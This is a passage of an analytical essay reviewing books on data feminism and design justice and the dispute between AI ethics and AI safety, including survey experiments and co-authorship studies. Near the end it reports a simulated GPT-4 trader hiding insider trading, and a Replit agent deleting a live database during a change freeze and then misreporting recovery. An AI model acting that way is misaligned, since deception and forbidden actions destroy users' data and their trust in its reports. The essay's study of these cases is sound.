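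The figures are approximate. Isabel Carter, the research assistant who did the counting, looked up people's race and gender online without asking them, and warned that some might not have disclosed that they were transgender or nonbinary. Carter also entered General Motors as "white" and "man", because it appeared in the book for its discrimination. And a share of citations measures representation, which D'Ignazio and Klein elsewhere call "window dressing" if institutions stay the same. Still, they published the results of a test they had failed, which few authors do.

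### What the 2024 paper changes

*Data Feminism for AI* keeps the seven principles but gives money a much larger role. Klein and D'Ignazio write that in 2020 they did not yet have to deal with the near-total corporate "capture" of AI research, so examining power must now include examining capitalism. In their example, tenant screening, landlords can buy predictions about whether a tenant will pay, based on eviction, arrest and credit records. Tenants can find out very little about a landlord's history of unfair evictions, and Klein and D'Ignazio would build systems for the tenants.

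They also propose two possible new principles. One concerns the environment, because data centres use large amounts of water and electricity while poorer countries suffer most from climate change. They note that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, up 20% on the year before, though that figure covers the whole company, not just AI.

The other concerns consent, both in sexual deepfakes and in the use of people's photos, art and writing to train models. Klein and D'Ignazio start from Planned Parenthood's definition, in which consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Reversibility would be especially hard to achieve, since deleting a photo from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. They want consent to be collective as well as individual, but don't explain what should happen when members of a group disagree.

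The paper's weakest technical claim is that AI models are "status quo machines" because they produce output from the centre of a probability distribution. That is hard to reconcile with models having proved long-open conjectures. A model can do original mathematics and still repeat stereotypes about women, so the social criticism stands, but it must rest on evidence about particular systems rather than on how models generate text.

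### The airport scanner

Costanza-Chock opens *Design Justice* with a trip through Detroit's airport in June 2017. They are nonbinary and present as feminine, and they knew before reaching the scanner that it would probably flag them.

When a traveller entered the scanner, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer looked at them and pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The machine scanned the body with millimetre waves, and its software compared the body's shape with the one expected for the chosen sex. Areas that deviated too far appeared in yellow on an outline of a body. The software flagged Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer chose "female" and their chest if the officer chose "male", so neither choice would let them through.

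After an alarm, an officer of the gender the traveller presented as would pat them down, and this step also allowed for only two genders. On this occasion, a male officer said he would do it. Costanza-Chock asked whether he was going to check what they preferred, and his female colleague stopped him and did the search herself in front of a line of passengers.

The buttons, the software and the rule for searches were all based on the assumption that everyone is either male or female, with a body to match, so even a considerate, unprejudiced officer had to act on it. Costanza-Chock notes that the same checkpoints also burden Sikhs and Muslims who cover their heads, disabled people with prostheses, and Black women, whose hair officers often search.

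TSA (2022) announced that it was working with the manufacturer on a gender-neutral replacement for the scanner software, and credited its partnership with "community stakeholders". According to TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, the new algorithm would reach airports nationwide by the end of June 2023 and halve the false alarm rate. The two books tend to treat this kind of technical repair as insufficient, but removing the choice of button would remove a real source of humiliation. Still, it is hard to tell from an overall rate who would benefit. If one passenger in a hundred is transgender, false alarms could halve overall without becoming any rarer for transgender passengers.

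The rules for searches then moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025, after President Trump's executive order recognising only two unchangeable sexes, TSA barred transgender officers from conducting pat-downs, a policy that one officer has challenged in court. Briefly's *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* cites internal documents stating that searches now depend on the biological sex of both the traveller and the officer. A gender-neutral scanner can therefore lead to a less accommodating search for a transgender traveller than in 2017. This supports Costanza-Chock's view that the machine is only one part of the system.

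### What a personal case can show

One person's experience is enough to refute the claim that a system works for everyone. It can also reveal why a system fails, which is the main strength of the scanner story. Costanza-Chock could explain why either button would cause an alarm and predict that it would happen again. Broussard, by contrast, could learn little from her mammogram about whether the model would find the next cancer.

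The story can't show how often other transgender travellers set off alarms, or how their burden compares with that of someone with a prosthesis. Some wider evidence comes from GAO, Congress's auditor, though this is also testimony rather than a measured rate. In November 2022, GAO reported that TSA officials at four airports and representatives of seven outside organisations had said scanners could send some passengers, including transgender people, for extra screening more often.

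Buolamwini's work is a good model for the next step, because she started with her own face and went on to test commercial systems. A similar test would be harder at an airport. To compare alarm rates, TSA would have to record which travellers are transgender, and many would have good reason not to want a security agency to know. D'Ignazio and Klein use the term "paradox of exposure" for situations like this, where the people who stand to gain most from being counted may also face the most danger from it.

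### The Design Justice Network's principles

The term "design justice" comes from a community rather than from Costanza-Chock. The community began in Detroit in 2015 with a workshop of thirty designers, artists, technologists and organisers. They wanted to get beyond "design for good", since good intentions had not stopped designers from reproducing inequality. The Design Justice Network released its ten principles in their current form in 2018, and more than 300 people and organisations had adopted them by the time *Design Justice* appeared.

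Under the principles, designers should centre the people a design directly affects and judge it by its impact on them rather than by their own intentions. The designer should be a facilitator rather than an expert, because everyone is an expert on their own experience. Communities should lead the work, control the outcome and share in the knowledge it produces. Before proposing anything new, designers should look for what already works locally. They should also work towards healing, liberation from oppressive systems and a sustainable relationship with the earth.

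Costanza-Chock defines design justice as a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens. This means asking who designs a system, who benefits from it and whom it harms. D'Ignazio and Klein ask similar questions about data. The manufacturer and the government made the decisions about the scanner, which was supposed to make passengers in general more secure, but a few groups underwent most of the searches. Costanza-Chock adds that sometimes a system should not be built at all, as Broussard concluded about face recognition in policing.

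The principles are much easier to apply to the feminicide classifier than to the scanner. The activists who used the classifier were a small group with a shared purpose. An airport scanner directly affects everyone who flies, including people who would accept more searches in return for a small gain in safety. Centring "those who are directly impacted" doesn't settle whether a transgender traveller's interest in dignity should outweigh that preference. A designer could reasonably decide that it should, but would then be applying a theory of justice, not just facilitating.

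### Objections to participation and activist data

The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues have warned that "participation is not a design fix for machine learning". Companies can invite people to a workshop for appearance's sake, take their knowledge without giving anything back, or consult them after making all the important decisions. Klein and D'Ignazio accept this and propose involving people earlier, as Maria Antoniak and her colleagues did when they asked pregnant people and health workers about their hopes and fears for a chatbot before anyone had built one.

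A simple test of genuine participation is whether participants can refuse something the designers want. The anti-feminicide activists did so when they rejected full automation. The test is much harder to meet for large language models, as Klein and D'Ignazio admit, because only organisations with enormous amounts of data and computing power can train them. By the time a community group sees such a model, the group can usually decide only how to use it. Participation also takes time, and Sandra Braman points out in her series editor's introduction to *Design Justice* that even the keenest participants have daily lives to attend to.

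Another worry is that activist data makes communities prove what they already know. Warren's neighbours in Detroit knew without a map that drivers were killing their children. D'Ignazio and Klein raise this problem themselves and cite the communications researcher Candice Lanius, who argues that people in power accept anecdotes from people like themselves but demand endless statistics from minorities. In Mexico, María Salguero mapped killings of women, and government commissions and international courts added their own findings, but none of this led to comprehensive action. Publishing only figures about harm can also lead people to see a group only as victims.

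They propose combining data with organising and protest, and giving communities control over how statistics describe them. This is sensible, but people who ask for numbers are not always trying to avoid acting. An official with a limited budget needs to know which street corner is the most dangerous. The injustice in Detroit was that residents had to find this out for themselves when the police already had the records.

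The last objection comes from sympathetic readers who can't work out how to apply the book. LaTeX Ninja's *Why the Digital Humanities Haven't Embraced Data Feminism*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that many scholars who use computers to study literature, history and culture dismiss the book because they assume it is only about gender, while those who are interested struggle to turn its broad principles into research decisions. They may agree that power matters but not know how to record what is missing from an archive or show it in a chart.

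The post is one person's impression of a field, and its author recommends an alternative, a working paper written with Elena Suárez Cronauer on putting the principles into practice. Klein and D'Ignazio list universities and public bodies that have adopted their ideas. But the complaint about methods is fair. "Consider context" could mean an afternoon spent reading a dataset's documentation or a year in the archives, and a researcher can't tell from the principle which is enough. The citation audit came closer to a working method because it had numbers and a named person to check them, but D'Ignazio and Klein still checked too late.

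## Where the authors stand between AI ethics and AI safety

People in AI ethics study systems already in use, while people in AI safety want to keep more powerful ones under control. The two groups argued for years before the public took much notice. In May 2023 about 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All five books came out before the statement, so the authors' views on it have to come from interviews and later papers.

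### What the authors have said

Broussard came closest to a direct answer. When Vo asked her about the statement in June 2023, she replied that conversations should centre on the harms that AI does to real people every day. Her main example was a Rotterdam algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, which reporters from Wired and Lighthouse Reports had obtained and tested. She said that it only identified recent immigrants. That was an exaggeration, since the reporters found that it also gave higher risk scores to women and parents, but it did count weak Dutch language skills against people. The city had stopped using it in 2021.

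She did not argue that extinction is impossible, and she gave no reasons for her view. She probably thinks of extinction as a film plot, because earlier in the interview she had warned against confusing real AI with Hollywood's. She also has a record of underrating what AI can do, which is another reason not to take her view on trust.

Klein and D'Ignazio made the contrast part of their theory in 2024. Under the principle about emotion and embodiment, they compare powerful people who warn of "future hypothetical harm" with equally expert researchers, among them women, queer people and people of colour, who study the harm AI is doing now and whose own lives help them see it. One example is LAION, which publishes huge collections of web images for training AI. Teams led by Black women had documented misogyny, racism and pornography in the data. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, LAION took note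 only when white researchers at Stanford replicated the work.

The Stanford researchers did not quite replicate the earlier teams' work, because they searched for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess. The law may explain LAION's reaction better than the researchers' race does. The earlier teams still deserve credit for showing that the data needed checking.

The contrast between the powerful and the marginalised also fits the events of 2023 rather loosely. Brauner and Chan (2023) point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI signed the extinction statement. One signatory, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, thinks that AI replacing humanity is a more serious threat than discrimination, but adds that discrimination needs urgent attention too. A famous professor does have more power than a welfare claimant in Rotterdam, which is a good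 reason to ask whose warnings are heard, but it doesn't show whether a warning is true.

Green and Costanza-Chock do not seem to have taken a public position on existential risk. Before the book, Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* used the airport scanner to discuss how people design AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) quotes Costanza-Chock as saying that design justice "goes beyond fairness", because it involves asking whether a system could overturn oppression instead of reproducing it. Green has kept to government algorithms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him calling a plan to spread AI across the US federal government a "recipe for disaster", since similar algorithms had cut vulnerable people off from healthcare. None of this implies that either of them dismisses existential risk, since they may not have a view on it.

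### The distraction argument

The usual case against talking about extinction is the distraction argument. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat it as one of two tensions that keep the fields apart. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Society has limited attention, money and talent to spend on the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings about extinction use up some of what would otherwise go to harms that AI is already causing.
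3. Those harms are real and fall mostly on marginalised people, while extinction is improbable.
4. So people should give less attention to extinction and more to present harms.

Broussard and *Data Feminism* assert parts of this, mainly that present harms are real and better evidenced. They do not show that warnings about extinction take resources away from anything else. Other writers were blunter in 2023. *Nature* ran an editorial against "fearmongering narratives", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2023) wanted regulators to rely on research into real harms, not "glorified press releases". Some critics add that technology companies benefit when regulators worry about future machines instead of current products.

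Much of the argument depends on the claim that extinction is improbable. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI researchers defend this claim by citing the physical limits that a rogue system would face and the many opportunities people would have to intervene. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of attention. A critic can fairly answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, or whether a given research programme would reduce it.

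Häggström's *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) gives the most direct reply. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the conflict rests largely on misunderstandings. In a 2024 manuscript of the chapter, he argues that machines could exceed human abilities, possibly soon, and that such machines could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. If he is right, staying silent about the danger would be reckless even if it freed some money for other work.

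He also complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the danger is unreal. He suggests that people who see society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised may struggle with a risk that would kill everyone equally. This is the weakest part of his case, because it explains why someone might hold a belief but doesn't address the reasons for it, and the essay in Noema does offer reasons.

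### Whether one worry crowds out another

Häggström's better point is that attention to AI's dangers need not be a fixed sum. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on the subject, $80 million of it on ethics. If alarm about safety raises safety's share to half, ethics loses $30 million. But if that alarm also leads the foundations to spend $200 million in all, ethics gets $100 million, which is $20 million more than before. Ethics breaks even at a total of $160 million. As he says, which of these happens is an empirical question.

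According to Häggström, several measures suggest that AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023, after that spring's extinction warnings. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and would have raised interest in every kind of AI risk, so these measures can't show what effect the warnings had. Experiments can better isolate that effect.

The largest are three online survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One had 3,000 American participants, another had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines, and every other participant saw five, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT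 to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

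| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
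| Their impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in perceived impact looks like a sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. Participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. So extinction headlines do not seem to make ordinary readers care less about biased algorithms, at least not straight away.

The safety side has overstated what these experiments show. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes them to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But a participant can give every danger a high rating, while a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is right that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and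 regulatory attention are diverted.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. But racial bias is not on that list, so the people in Broussard's examples might gain little if advocates changed their message.

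### Policies that do conflict

Some choices would divide the two fields even if attention were unlimited. The clearest example is whether developers should publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many safety researchers worry that anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission and try to strip out its safeguards. But keeping the weights secret leaves control with a few companies, which concerns many ethicists. Klein and D'Ignazio welcome the push for open models, though they think it does little to bring small groups into the design. A government can set a threshold above which a model must stay closed, but the two sides will disagree about where to set it if one fears misuse and the other fears monopoly.

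Technical fixes can conflict as well. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased language models against marginalised groups. A filter might do this by treating the names of those groups as signs of toxic speech. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be either alone.

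In other cases, one policy serves both AI ethics and AI safety. Klein and D'Ignazio quote approvingly from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for testing systems before use. The same tests could cover both discrimination and dangerous abilities, although someone would still have to decide how many hours to spend on each.

### Whether justice can become technical work

Safety researchers, in turn, argue that ethicists who want a different model need to specify what should change in its data, objective or tests, because an engineer can't put "justice" into a training run. They say critiques of a whole society often lack that detail. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

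The books answer this complaint by arguing that the problem is not only technical. Green would fund schools and treatment as well as adjust a risk score, and Costanza-Chock would sometimes have the engineer build nothing. Demands for justice can also produce quite definite specifications. The activists who worked with D'Ignazio on feminicide wanted a tool that finds articles and leaves the reading to people, a request any programmer can understand. The MIT Press has announced a second book by Green, *Algorithmic Realism*, for October 2026 and promises a step-by-step guide for data scientists who want to contribute to social justice, so Green at least seems to think the complaint deserves an answer.

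AI safety once had the same problem, since "make the machine share human values" is no easier to program than "be just". In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned part of that goal into five problems engineers could work on, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how people can supervise work they can't fully check. Fairness metrics did something similar for justice, but the authors object that most of the meaning was lost. Safety researchers want a specification, while the authors suspect that any specification short enough to use will leave out the history and power they care about. They are often right, but a team training a model for hundreds of millions of people still needs a specification.

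### Two measurements of the divide

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, then looked at who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship links fall within a camp. If researchers ignored the camps when choosing co-authors, the figure would be about half.

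Yet 51% of the authors with two or more papers had mixed scores, which is hard to reconcile with two separate camps. The paper's other figures suggest an explanation. Among links involving safety authors, 73.5% stay within safety, and for ethics the share is 68.2%. For every 100 links between the camps, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a camp would then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the headline figure. This works only if the count has no separate category for mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to the nearer camp. If they left them out, the headline figure omits about half of the authors with two or more papers.

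The 51% figure has a weakness too, because a single word from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed. The most informative result may be how closely co-authorship links the two groups. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random, so the separation is real but moderate. The data also exclude preprints, where much safety research first appears.

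Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, including preprints. They took every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and a similar number of safety papers, some of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how much it combines the two fields' concerns.

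| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
| Bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. Someone who writes about bias in hiring software has no duty to discuss rogue AI, and most papers in any field don't discuss neighboring fields. The 95.4% figure shows that the public quarrel takes up very little of the research.

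Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to be quiet come from ethicists, though the numbers are small. The two researchers also scored 272 papers. Their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check. I trust the broad proportions more than the exact split among the 163.

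### What is still hypothetical

When Klein and D'Ignazio wrote of hypothetical harm in early 2024, researchers had already caught a language model deceiving people in a test. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and then hid that it had done so. That was a simulation, but agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, have since done real damage. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the database. Replit's chief executive apologised.

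An AI system has taken a forbidden action, deleting a database, and then misinformed its user, which is the kind of failure safety researchers had warned about. The harm was far smaller than extinction, which remains a forecast.

Algorithmic bias persists. In August 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics published a test of language models that summarise notes for social workers. He took the records of 617 older people from a London council, swapped the sex of each person, and had the models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and in more serious terms than identical problems in women, which could lead a council to offer women less care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Many English councils use AI for this work but rarely disclose which models, so Rickman's result shows that this bias could affect their clients, but not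 how often it does.

Neither company wanted these results. Häggström ends by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it face the same obstacle, because the leading companies do not know how to control what they build. Häggström wants the two groups to unite against the accelerationists, who think that caution and regulation are the real danger. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that an existential catastrophe could build up from many smaller, connected disruptions. On that view, some present harms are early stages of the catastrophe, though each link would need evidence, and it is hard to see such a link for some harms, such as the soap dispenser's.

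Better control would not satisfy these writers. Klein and D'Ignazio would still object to a tenant-screening system that was fully under control and did precisely what landlords want. Green makes the same point with an imaginary risk tool that never makes a mistake. Roytburg and Miller write that a truly safe system must be just. In the ordinary sense, though, a system is safe if it does what the people controlling it want, and the books are largely about who those people are.

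### Evidence of the books' influence

Neither study of the divide measures the influence of any book. The distraction argument, that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, is also older than all five books. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, published two years before *Artificial Unintelligence*. Broussard, Klein and D'Ignazio joined this dispute, but there is no evidence that they started it.

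There is some evidence of a narrower influence, mostly within AI ethics or close to it. Klein and D'Ignazio cite seven academic and six public-sector works that adopted their principles, at least one of them by D'Ignazio herself. Roytburg and Miller cite *Data Feminism* when they explain how ethicists think about failure, though Miller works at Emory, where Klein teaches. A Duke University website hosts the introduction to *Design Justice*, which suggests that someone there has assigned it to students.

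If the books had influenced the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, safety papers would cite and respond to their arguments, or safety courses would assign them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their list of papers, so a researcher could check whether the 163 that engage with or combine the two fields cite any of the five books. A citation in an introduction would be much weaker evidence of influence than an experiment changed because of one of the books.
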